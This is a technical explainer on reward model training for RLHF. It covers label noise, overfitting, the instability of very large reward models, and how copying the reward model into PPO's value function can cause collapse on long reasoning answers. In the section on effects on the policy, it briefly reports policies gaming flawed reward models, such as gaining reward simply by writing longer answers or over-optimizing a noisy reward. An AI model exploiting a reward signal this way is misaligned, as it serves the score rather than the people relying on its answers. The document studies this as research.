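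Real labeling mistakes are also less evenly spread than random swaps, and they must be found before they can be filtered out. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the public dataset HH-RLHF, with the data in a different order for each, and averaged the gap between the two answers' scores in each pair. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average favored the answer that the labeler had rejected, even though the models had trained on those labels.

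The average gap was a fairly good indicator of label quality. In the validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with average gaps near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. One such pair was two very similar follow-up questions to someone who wanted a running routine.

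Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next 20% performed close to chance. Flipping the labels in the lowest 20% made those pairs useful for training.

Flipping has a drawback that these tests do not measure. If 30% of people prefer B, their votes for B are not mistakes. Flipping them turns a 70% preference into a unanimous one and pushes the model toward the same inflated gap as memorization. GPT-4's agreement is a weak safeguard because GPT-4 may favor the same answers as the majority.

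Label smoothing is a gentler method that replaces a label of 1 with 1 − α, so that the loss for every pair is lowest at a finite reward gap of ln((1 − α) / α). This gap is 2.20 with α = 0.1 and 0.85 with α = 0.3. A gap of 0.85 is right for a pair on which 70% of people agree, but too small for one on which 99% agree. Wang and colleagues found smoothing particularly helpful on the strongest tenth of preferences, where, without smoothing, the training loss fell quickly toward zero while the validation loss rose. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate probability of error for each pair from features such as the length of the answers, rather than using one setting for all pairs.

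A margin subtracts an amount from the gap between two answers' scores before the loss is computed, so the model has to score clearly different answers further apart. Wang and colleagues report that margins based on the average gap across their ten models improved accuracy in almost all cases. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Meta's researchers found that margins helped Llama 2's reward model on clearly different answers but hurt it on similar ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and reports that its method tolerated noise concentrated on close comparisons.

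Adding a margin did not stop reward models from overfitting to noise in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. On the original validation labels, the standard model and the model with only a margin both peaked in accuracy after about 4,500 steps and then declined. They scored higher on those labels than the models trained with flipped or smoothed labels, but their accuracy fluctuated much more on validation sets that GPT-4 had relabeled or cleaned. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on the original labels would therefore have favored models that had learned the noise.

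### Rarely compared answers

In the earlier three-answer example, one unlucky vote drove a score up without limit. An answer that has won its only comparison has a win-to-loss ratio of 1/0, which no finite gap in scores can match.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a single misleading comparison can ruin a reward model, however large the dataset. If each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving a particular rare pair of answers, that pair appears exactly once about 37% of the time. If the worse answer wins 27% of comparisons between the two, the chance that the pair appears only once and the worse answer wins is about 10%. The loss on new comparisons can then exceed its minimum by any amount. The estimated rewards converge to the true ones if every pair keeps a fixed share of the data as the dataset grows.

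The proof assumes that each answer has its own independent score. A neural network is less prone to this overfitting because much of its score for an answer that appears only once comes from what it learned about similar answers. But almost all answers in RLHF data are rarely compared, so the network depends heavily on this generalization, which weakens with further epochs.

The same theory suggests why stopping early works. If all scores start equal, then after one step of training each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the earlier example with a thousand comparisons between answers 1 and 2, answer 1 wins about 731 and loses 269. Even if it also loses its single comparison with answer 3, its wins minus losses come to +461, compared with +1 for answer 3, so it still has the highest score. The scores are still poor estimates, since answer 2 scores far below answer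 3 although both have a true reward of 0.

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to keep this protection while training for longer. After each epoch, the algorithm mixes every label with the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

With β = 0.7, a recorded vote for A starts as a label of 1. If the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred after the first epoch, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The reward gap that minimizes the loss for that pair is now 0.94 instead of infinity.

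When a pair has many comparisons, its scores move quickly and approach the true preference before the labels change much. The scores for rare pairs barely move at first, so the model's prediction stays near 50% and pulls the label toward 0.5 before the vote can produce an extreme score.

Running the algorithm for too long can also erase all the information in the reward model. In the mathematical model that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the only stable end point is a label of 0.5 and a gap of 0 for every pair. Their guarantee requires training to stop while β times the training time is still far below 1. The neural network experiments used β = 0.7, so the guarantee does not cover them, and the only support for the method there is experimental.

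Zhu and colleagues used a 6B gold reward model to label comparisons from HH-RLHF. With their training method, which uses the model's own predictions, the loss on unseen comparisons kept falling until training converged, whereas standard training began to overfit after one or two epochs. They also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which by itself helps to prevent a rising loss. Larger reward models gained more from the method after the first epoch, possibly because they predicted the labels more accurately. If that explanation is right, size helps against overfitting with methods of this kind.

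### Effects on the policy

Inflated gaps distort the trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a 100-token answer incurred a penalty of about 1.4 for doubling every token's original probability. A correct gap of 0.85 would not offset that penalty, but a memorized gap of 5 would be more than three times its size. Dividing all scores by a constant can correct uniform inflation, but it doesn't help when training has inflated some gaps much more than others.

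An overfitted model can also be confidently wrong on answers unlike its training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models tended to score unseen pairs by length and compliance, and had to memorize cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Swapping half the labels leaves no usable preference signal, and in *Aligning to Illusions* it raised the correlation between length and reward to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean labels. A policy trained on such scores can get more reward just by writing longer answers.

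Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from PPO to test how noisy reward models affect it. Late in training, policies that used the standard or margin-only reward model suddenly moved much further from the starting model, with large fluctuations. For policies whose reward models were trained with flipped or smoothed labels, the KL divergence grew steadily. GPT-4 also rated these policies clearly less harmful, with smaller gains in helpfulness.

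Zhu and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a 125-million-parameter policy. With standard reward model training, the policy over-optimized within a few thousand steps, even though they used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. When they used iterative data smoothing instead, the true reward kept rising.

An extra epoch does not always cause such trouble. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on an 8B policy with 17 reward models, and several of the reward models that led to good policies had been trained for more than one epoch. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they kept the KL penalty. They also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a decline late in a run would not have lowered their results.

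## Why training a very large reward model can be unstable

OpenAI did not explain the instability it reported in 175B reward models, so any explanation has to be inferred from its published training recipe and from the trouble other developers have had with large models. It also has to account for why the 6B model trained without difficulty. Both sizes presumably learned from the same comparisons with the same loss, and both needed a new output layer, so none of these factors can be the whole cause unless its effect worsens with model size.

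### Larger networks tolerate fewer learning rates

The most likely cause of the instability is the learning rate, because a rate that is safe for a small network can be too high for a large one. Adam, the algorithm OpenAI used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, however large its gradient is.

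A reward model's output layer computes the score by multiplying each value from the layer below by a weight and adding the results. Suppose each value has size 1 and every weight change pushes the score in the same direction. At OpenAI's learning rate of 9e-6, the first training step moves the score by 0.04 in a network 4,096 values wide and by 0.18 in one 20,480 values wide. The other layers also add up their inputs, so the effect compounds.

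Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, measured how sensitive networks similar to GPT-3 are to the learning rate. They trained each size at seven learning rates, the highest 1,000 times the lowest, and averaged how far the final loss at each rate was above the best one. Sensitivity grew with the number of parameters. It grew faster when they added layers than when they widened them, so the width arithmetic explains only part of the effect. Their lowest rate was more than 30 times OpenAI's, so their numbers don't carry over to reward models, though the trend may.

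One failure that researchers have reproduced arises in the attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. At high learning rates, the products grow until all the weight falls on a single token, and the loss diverges. In their experiments, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Normalizing the queries and keys let a 1.2-billion-parameter model train at a learning rate of 0.3, but GPT-3 doesn't have this normalization.

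OpenAI's supervised training runs also suggest that a very large model needs a lower learning rate. For the supervised models from which PPO started, Ouyang and colleagues compared several learning rates at each size and chose 1.04e-5 for the 6B model and 2.45e-6 for the 175B one. If the 175B reward model needed the same reduction, its best rate was about 2e-6, and the 9e-6 that suited the 6B reward model would have been about four times too high. This estimate is guesswork, because the 175B supervised model also used smaller batches, which usually call for a lower rate, and the 1.3B model ended up with a lower rate than the 6B one.

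Other developers have cut the learning rate by less when fine-tuning large models. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) used 1e-5 for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 5.5e-6 for the 70B version. *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024) halved the rate for 70B models, from 2e-5 to 1e-5, but used its lowest rate, 5e-6, for the small model Mistral-7B, citing stability. The choice of pretrained model can thus matter more for the learning rate than a tenfold difference in size.

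Small reward models are usually not very sensitive to training settings. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), a 7B reward model's validation accuracy stayed between 80.0% and 81.4% across a tenfold range of learning rates and one or two epochs of training. No comparable sweep exists for a 175B reward model.

The obvious remedy is a lower learning rate, but it can slow learning, which is a problem for a reward model trained on its data only once. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports sudden jumps in the training loss of language models for chemistry. The jumps never occurred in networks with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely in deeper ones. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed learning and left a higher final loss.

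### A run of about 519 updates

OpenAI's single pass over its comparisons took only about 519 updates. Short fine-tuning runs were known to cause problems before InstructGPT. The best evidence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its larger version, BERT-Large, has only 340 million parameters but was big for its time.

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the random seeds. On the three smaller datasets, some runs diverged and did about as well as always guessing the most common label. The number of updates below is calculated from their batch size of 16 and three epochs.

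| Task | Training examples | Updates per run | Standard deviation of the validation score across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | about 470 | 0.069 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | about 690 | 0.061 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,600 | about 1,600 | 0.101 |
| Is a sentence positive or negative? (SST) | 67,000 | about 12,600 | 0.003 |

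OpenAI trained for 519 updates, which is between the lengths of the two shortest runs in the table. In those two runs, scores typically differed between seeds by 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale. The tasks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the table alone does not prove that short runs caused the failures.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, separated the effect of training length from the effect of dataset size. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed than on the full data when they trained for the usual three epochs, or fewer than 200 updates. When they repeated the 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across all three tasks.

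In the failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers, so training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The models had therefore not memorized anything. A 175B reward model stuck at that loss would have been easy to spot.

Size also mattered for BERT, since the smaller BERT-Base did not fail when fine-tuned in the same way. But Mosbach and colleagues fixed BERT-Large without shrinking it, partly by restoring a correction to Adam's first steps that the standard recipe had left out. Without the correction, the first step was about three times too large. That mistake cannot explain OpenAI's trouble, because OpenAI set Adam to discount old gradients much faster. With those settings, leaving out the correction would have made the first step smaller and later steps at most about 10% larger.

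Mosbach and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate combined with longer training made BERT much more stable. For reward models, training for longer on the same comparisons means a second epoch, which risks overfitting. Smaller batches would allow more updates without a second epoch. With 16 prompts per batch instead of 64, one epoch would take 2,075 updates, although each would follow a noisier gradient.

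Warm-up protects the first updates by raising the learning rate gradually from near zero. Wortsman and colleagues found that longer warm-up helped their larger models most, and that without it these models were unstable at the highest learning rate. Their standard warm-up lasted 5,000 updates, almost ten times as long as OpenAI's entire reward model run. Ouyang and colleagues used a short warm-up for PPO and none for supervised fine-tuning, and they mention none for the reward model. Warming up over the first 10% of that run, as in the BERT recipe, would have taken 52 updates.

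*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) still found significant variance between seeds in language models fine-tuned on standard benchmarks. But differences between seeds do not always grow with model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while those of the smaller models never did.

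### The new output layer

A reward model starts with pretrained weights everywhere except in its output layer, which has to be new. When Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large, the new layer had 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, yet changing only its random starting weights affected the results about as much as changing the order of the training data. One set of starting weights ranked among the top three on all four tasks.

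Random output weights can do more damage in a wide network. The gradient that reaches the layer below equals the output weights multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the BERT experiments, the weight vector has a length of about 1.3 at a width of 4,096 and 2.9 at a width of 20,480. The initial scores grow in proportion to this length, so a wide reward model can start out arbitrarily giving one of two answers a much higher score.

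Adam cancels out the overall size of a gradient, so with Adam it is doubtful that these large gradients damage the pretrained weights through their size, as is commonly explained. Adam does keep the gradient's direction, and during the first updates it moves every pretrained weight by a full step in a direction that depends on random numbers. Warm-up limits the damage by shrinking those steps.

Starting the output weights at zero should help more directly. All scores are then 0 and no gradient reaches the pretrained layers at first, so the output layer starts learning labelers' preferences before the other layers change. The closest experiments are discouraging, though. Wortsman and colleagues shrank the initial output weights as networks widened, along with two other changes, and saw no measurable improvement at their largest size. Low-variance initialization did not help the chemistry models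 either. But both tests involved pretraining, where the whole network starts out random, so they are weak evidence about adding one new layer to a trained network.

Developers can also protect the pretrained weights with LoRA, which keeps them frozen. *Large Action Models* (2024) trained its reward model this way. It is less clear whether LoRA prevents instability. In BERT's failed runs, the lower layers barely learned, and Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed optimization caused the damage to the upper layers, rather than the reverse. Freezing the weights limits the damage from a bad run, but the model may still learn nothing.

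### Loss spikes in large pretraining runs

Large models can become unstable even at low learning rates. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) compared four language models trained at Meta. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed no explosive jumps in the loss, and the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable. The loss of the 546-billion-parameter model spiked repeatedly, although its learning rate was a fifth of the rate used for the two smallest models.

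Molybog and colleagues attribute the instability to the Adam optimizer. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a tiny constant (here 1e-8) to the number it divides by. In a very large network, the gradients of some early layers can shrink below this constant, and those layers almost stop changing. Very large batches also average out the noise, so the gradients in these layers stay nearly the same from step to step. Then an unusual batch produces a larger gradient. The constant no longer keeps the updates small, and Adam moves nearly all of the layer's weights by a full step at once, in a direction that has little to do with reducing the loss. The loss jumps, which makes the next gradients larger still, and the cycle repeats.

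This theory fits a 519-update run poorly. The snapshots that support it come from around update 150,000, and the 546B model was trained with batches of 65,536 examples. OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a reward model after pretraining, so the gradients in its early layers might have been tiny from the start, but nobody has published measurements of them.

More recent pretraining reports link spikes to the learning rate schedule. In *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the six runs that held the learning rate at its peak had 43% to 67% of their spike episodes in the first 40% of training, compared with 91% in a smaller run whose rate declined. OpenAI lowered its reward model's learning rate along a similar curve, so this evidence suggests that the risk of a spike was highest in roughly the first 200 updates.

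The remedies used in pretraining do not transfer well to such a short run. Molybog and colleagues recount that Google's researchers dealt with spikes by going back about 100 updates and skipping 200 to 500 batches of data. Skipping 500 batches would have discarded almost all of OpenAI's reward model data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, describes skipping only the affected update, returning its data to later batches, and lowering the learning rate if the spike continues. This method would suit a reward model better because no comparison is lost. But it requires catching the spike as it happens, and *K2-Horizon* reports that gradient size gives a warning only in the last ten steps.

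### Rounding errors and drifting scores

The 16-bit format OpenAI used for weights and intermediate results, fp16, cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and near 100 its values are 1/16 apart. The alternative, bf16, has a far wider range, but its values near 100 are 0.5 apart.

Coarse rounding matters for reward models because the comparison loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so both scores could drift upward together. Near 100, bf16 rounds scores to the nearest 0.5, so a gap of 0.85 would become either 0.5 or 1.

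*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in ordinary language models. Adding the same constant to the scores of all possible next tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged, so a shared drift in the scores is harmless in exact arithmetic. But the Adam optimizer produces such a drift because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. In networks with 28 million parameters, rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude, and then the loss diverged. Storing everything in the output layer as bf16 made the failure happen earlier, while computing that layer in 32 bits prevented it for all five random seeds.

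The same thing probably did not happen at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues used deliberately high learning rates, and their runs appeared stable for a long time before they failed. In 519 updates at OpenAI's learning rate, the output layer of a network 20,480 values wide could shift the scores by at most about 50, again assuming that every value entering that layer has size 1. Near 50, fp16 can still distinguish scores about 0.03 apart. Overflow in the middle of the network is more plausible, because larger networks can produce larger intermediate values. But fp16 does work at smaller sizes. *DogeRM* (2024) used it for a Llama 2 reward model because the available GPUs did not support bf16.

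Protection against drift is cheap in any case. Chen and colleagues warn that a 32-bit output layer is expensive for a language model, which needs an output for every token in its vocabulary. A reward model has one output, so the extra cost is negligible. Another safeguard is a penalty on scores far from zero. Language model developers use one called z-loss, and it prevented the divergence in these experiments. A reward model could use the equivalent

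λ × ( r(x, y_preferred) + r(x, y_rejected) )².

With λ = 0.0001, scores of 103 and 101 add 4.2 to the loss, while scores of 1 and −1, which have the same gap, add nothing. The penalty fixes the zero point during training, including each prompt's separate zero point. It constrains the scale only weakly, since scores of 50 and −50 also add nothing.

Many developers instead adjust the scores after training. *Large Action Models* and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) both use a sigmoid function to map rewards into a fixed range before PPO. This protects the policy and the value function from extreme scores, but it can't repair a reward model whose training failed. It can also nearly erase the differences between good answers, because the sigmoid turns scores of 0 and 2 into 0.50 and 0.88, but scores of 3 and 5 into 0.95 and 0.99.

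### Was the problem size or recipe?

Developers have since trained reward models of comparable size and larger. Meta built a 70B reward model for Llama 2 in 2023, and in 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B Reward, which has almost twice as many parameters as OpenAI's 175B model. Size alone therefore does not make a 175B reward model untrainable. These releases are weaker evidence of how often training fails, because developers rarely describe the runs they discard.

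Published recipes do not show learning rates falling steadily as reward models get larger. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B at 2e-6, with warm-up over the first 3% of training. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* used a rate ten times higher, 2e-5, for reward models including one with 70B parameters. The only adjustments it lists for the 70B model are more GPUs and a batch size of 2 instead of 4. This suggests that size alone does not make a high learning rate unsafe, although the two works also differ in pretrained model, data and batch size, all of which affect what rate is safe. Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models are still not firmly established.

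OpenAI reported lower validation loss for 175B reward models, so presumably some runs went well, which also suggests that large size does not always prevent successful training. In 2020, BERT-Large similarly failed with some random seeds and gave excellent results with others. Google's researchers had handled this by restarting training several times and keeping the best model, and later work found settings that made most restarts unnecessary.

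The most plausible explanation is that the larger model trained stably under a narrower range of settings, and that the recipe which suited the 6B model fell outside that range. A lower learning rate with warm-up would be the first thing to try, because it addresses the best-supported cause and also reduces the effect of a randomly initialized output layer. Finding the right settings might not have been worth the compute for OpenAI. At up to 7 petaflop/s-days per attempt, testing five learning rates with three seeds each could have taken about 105 petaflop/s-days, well above the 60 it used for reinforcement learning on its largest policy.

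## Using a reward model to start the value function

OpenAI's main objection to 175B reward models was that they were poor starting points for PPO's value function, which began each run as a copy of the reward model. A badly trained reward model can therefore harm PPO even if it ranks finished answers well. The amount of harm depends on how PPO calculates advantages from the value function's predictions.

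### From predictions to advantages

For each token, PPO computes a temporal-difference error, which measures how much that token changed the expected reward:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

V(s_t) is the value function's prediction just before the policy writes token t, and V(s_{t+1}) is its prediction just after. The reward r_t is only the KL penalty for every token except the last, where the algorithm adds the reward model's score. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but RLHF usually sets it to 1. After the last token there is no reward left to predict, so V is 0.

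This error credits a token only with the change in the very next prediction. If the value function is slow to notice that a token was good, the credit goes to later tokens. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper on simulated walking robots, therefore add the later errors as well, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, or Σ (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}.

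The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is the usual choice in PPO.

Suppose a four-token answer earns a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The table compares a value function that predicts well with one whose outputs are badly scaled.

| Token | Good prediction | δ | Advantage | Badly scaled prediction | δ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 2 | −3 | −1.03 |
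| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.48 | −1 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 3 | −2.5 | −2.03 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

PPO calculates the advantages backward from the last token. With good predictions, the last token's advantage is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the third token's is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.30, and so on, so PPO makes all four tokens more likely. With badly scaled predictions, it makes tokens 1 and 3 less likely and raises the probability of token 2 more than four times as strongly as it should. The answer and its reward are the same in both cases, so these errors come entirely from the value function.

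### Noise and bias

With λ = 0, each advantage is δ_t, so it depends heavily on the value function. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward actually received minus V(s_t). The badly scaled example then gives −1, 2, −2 and 0.5, almost the same as before, because λ hardly matters over four tokens.

The wrong signs in this example are therefore mostly noise, an error that averages out over many answers. The value function computes V(s_t) before the policy chooses token t, so an error in V(s_t) shifts the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount. In the earlier example, the policy wrote "Canberra" 70% of the time (reward 2) and otherwise "Sydney" (reward −1). A prediction of 4.1 instead of 1.1 gave both words negative advantages, but the advantage of "Sydney" was more negative, and lowering the probability of "Sydney" raises that of "Canberra".

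The policy computes the two probabilities from logits, one number for each word. In the plain policy gradient, sampling "Canberra" with advantage A changes the logit of "Canberra" in proportion to 0.3 × A, and sampling "Sydney" with advantage A changes that same logit in proportion to −0.7 × A.

| Prediction | Push on "Canberra" from a "Canberra" sample | Push on "Canberra" from a "Sydney" sample | Average push |
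|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (correct) | 0.27 | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.1 (too high by 3) | −0.63 | 3.57 | 0.63 |

The wrong prediction leaves the average push unchanged but makes individual pushes vary 3.5 times as much, so estimating the average equally precisely would take about 12 times as many samples. PPO has few samples to average over. InstructGPT used roughly eight answers per prompt, and most partial answers occur only once. PPO's clipping can also block some pushes and not others, and then the error in the prediction no longer cancels out exactly.

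When λ is below 1, an inaccurate value function also causes bias, an error that remains however many answers the policy writes. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more serious problem, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. The bias arises because later predictions depend on the chosen token. Suppose the value function overrates answers that open with an apology. The first word of an apology then raises the prediction too much, and the prediction falls by the same amount later, when the overestimate is corrected. With λ = 1, the rise and fall cancel. With λ = 0.95 and a correction 50 tokens later, only 8% of the fall counts against the first word, so PPO keeps rewarding apologies.

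### How copied weights can do damage

The comparison loss uses only the score at the last token. A reward model could therefore rank finished answers correctly while its outputs at earlier tokens swing between 2, −1 and 3. These swings would not matter if developers froze the model and used it only to score answers. But if they also copied it to start the value function, the first rounds of PPO would use advantages like those in the right half of the table.

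Unstable training, whatever its cause, might make a reward model's outputs at earlier tokens erratic even when its final scores are good. This could explain how 175B reward models reached a lower validation loss but made worse value functions. OpenAI published no outputs for unfinished answers, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives some evidence that a reward model's accuracy on finished answers is not enough to make PPO work well. Its 7B reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps, a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch. Yet PPO runs that started from the 200-step model gave unsatisfactory results. That model supplied both the reward and the value function's starting weights, so either could have caused the poor results.

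The value function can recover from a bad start because it keeps learning. Training minimizes the squared difference between each prediction and a target, which is usually the old prediction plus the advantage. In the badly scaled example, the targets are 0.97, 1.08, 0.97 and 1.00, all close to the actual reward of 1, so the value function could recover quickly with answers this short. But until then the policy trains on the bad advantages, and with longer answers the targets can be badly wrong.

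### Why developers copied the reward model

Unlike a network that has never seen preference data, a value function copied from the reward model can already distinguish better finished answers from worse ones, and its output at the last token is the reward itself. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, cites earlier research in which starting the value function this way greatly improved the first policy updates and reduced the policy's drift from its starting model.

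Copying the reward model into the value function is possible only because the value function is a separate network from the policy. A shared network would have to start as either the supervised model or the reward model. Separate networks also protect the policy from the value function's large gradients early in training, as Stiennon and colleagues intended. In their comparison, separate networks reached a higher reward than a shared one but used more memory. Havrilla and colleagues shared only frozen layers, which saves memory without exposing the policy to the value function's gradients.

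### Scores for unfinished answers

A reward model of any size may be a poor starting point for the value function, because it was trained to score only finished answers. Its loss does not constrain what it outputs partway through an answer.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives a 1B reward model's outputs at the tokens of a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". The first few outputs are −4.87, −4.47, −5.85 and −4.99. Near the end they rise through −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and the score at the end-of-text marker is 0.65. Outputs before that marker were almost always negative for every policy and reward model in the study.

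A value function copied from this reward model starts with the same outputs, so it predicts a reward of about −5 for most of a summary that will score 0.65. Setting the average score of human-written summaries to 0, as Stiennon and colleagues did, doesn't remove this error. This adds the same constant to the output at every token, so the gap between unfinished and finished text stays the same.

PPO nonetheless worked well in this reproduction. The best 6.9B policy was trained with a value function copied from the reward model and λ = 0.95, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Because the summaries had at most 53 tokens, rather than the thousands that answers with long reasoning can have, the final reward could still influence the targets for the earliest tokens.

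### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

Copied weights caused much more serious problems in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). "Long CoT" stands for long chain of thought, in which a model writes out extended reasoning before its answer. The ByteDance researchers trained the 32B version of Qwen2.5 on past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and other difficult mathematics problems. A rule-based checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of the reasoning.

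A reward model can affect PPO by supplying the reward or by providing the value function's starting weights. In this set-up the checker supplied the reward, so the reward model provided only the starting weights. With this initialization and λ = 0.95, the policy's answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and its accuracy fell. The checker did not favor short answers, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages.

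The researchers found that the copied value function gave lower values to earlier tokens, which they attribute to the text being incomplete at that point. As an answer progressed, the predictions rose whether or not the new tokens were any good. Each rise made the temporal-difference error too high, and these errors added up, so the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages.

A simplified case shows how low predictions can favor short answers. Suppose the value function predicts −5 at every point, and any answer earns a reward of 1. If the policy ends its answer now, the end marker has an advantage of 1 − (−5) = 6. If it instead writes another token and ends 50 tokens later, the prediction error occurs only at the end, so with λ = 0.95 the token written now has an advantage of 6 × 0.95^50, or about 0.46. Both advantages are positive, but the one for stopping is 13 times as large. Because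 the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, the policy learns to stop early.

The value function is slow to correct this error. 100 tokens before the end, the usual target is −5 + 0.95^100 × 6, or −4.96, although the actual reward is 1. The reward barely affects this target, so the value function learns mainly from its own mistaken predictions.

Incompleteness may not have been the only cause of the collapse. Reward model scores also have a different scale from the checker's rewards of 1 and −1, and the reward model may have learned little about which reasoning leads to correct answers. Reward model size does not explain why some runs succeeded and others failed, because Yuan and colleagues fixed the collapse without changing the model's size.

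### Pretraining and separate lambdas

Yuan and colleagues call their corrected method Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It makes two changes to ordinary PPO.

Before PPO begins, value pretraining freezes the policy, samples answers from it, and trains only the value function to predict the rewards of those answers. It uses λ = 1, so the target at every token is the total reward that actually followed. In the simplified case, the target 100 tokens before the end would be 1 instead of −4.96. Once the value function predicts well, it is saved and used to start later runs.

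During PPO, the value function's targets still use λ = 1, but the policy's advantages use a smaller value, normally 0.95. With λ = 1, the value function solves an ordinary regression problem, whereas with a smaller λ its own changing predictions are part of its target. The policy still benefits from a smaller λ because it reduces noise. In separate tests, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1.

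Yuan and colleagues also argue mathematically that any value function can be used with a different policy λ without adding bias, but this claim is too strong. Their formula still contains the value function's predictions at later tokens, and Schulman and colleagues showed that errors in these predictions cause bias when λ is below 1. The better argument for separate λ settings is that training the value function with λ = 1 makes its predictions more accurate, so they pass less bias on to the policy.

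A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and added five others. It also trained a 32B Qwen2.5 policy, this time without supervised fine-tuning, and started the value function from a reward model. Together the two papers cover every combination except one in the first:

| Value pretraining | Separate lambdas | AIME 2024 accuracy, Yuan and colleagues | AIME 2024 accuracy, *VAPO* |
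|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5.6% | 5% (ordinary PPO, without the other five changes) |
| No | Yes | not reported | 11% |
| Yes | No | 29.4% | 33% |
| Yes | Yes | 41.9% | 60% |

The accuracy is the average for a single attempt. Yuan and colleagues limited the text to about 8,000 tokens in these runs. With twice that limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO, which has no value function. Their headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares results at different limits. At the same limit, accuracy still improved greatly, from 5.6% to 41.9%.

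Value pretraining made the biggest difference in *VAPO*. Without it, the run collapsed in the same way as ordinary PPO, even with the other six changes in place. The losses from removing each of the seven changes separately total 123 points, but the full method is only 55 points better than ordinary PPO, so some changes evidently work only in combination with others.

Without separate lambdas, Yuan and colleagues report 29.4%, the same result as with λ = 1 for both networks. If that run used λ = 1 throughout, it shows that the policy needs a lower λ, but not that the value function needs a higher one. *VAPO* provides evidence for the latter. It attributes its drop from 60% to 33% to the fading of the reward signal, which happens only when the value function's λ is below 1.

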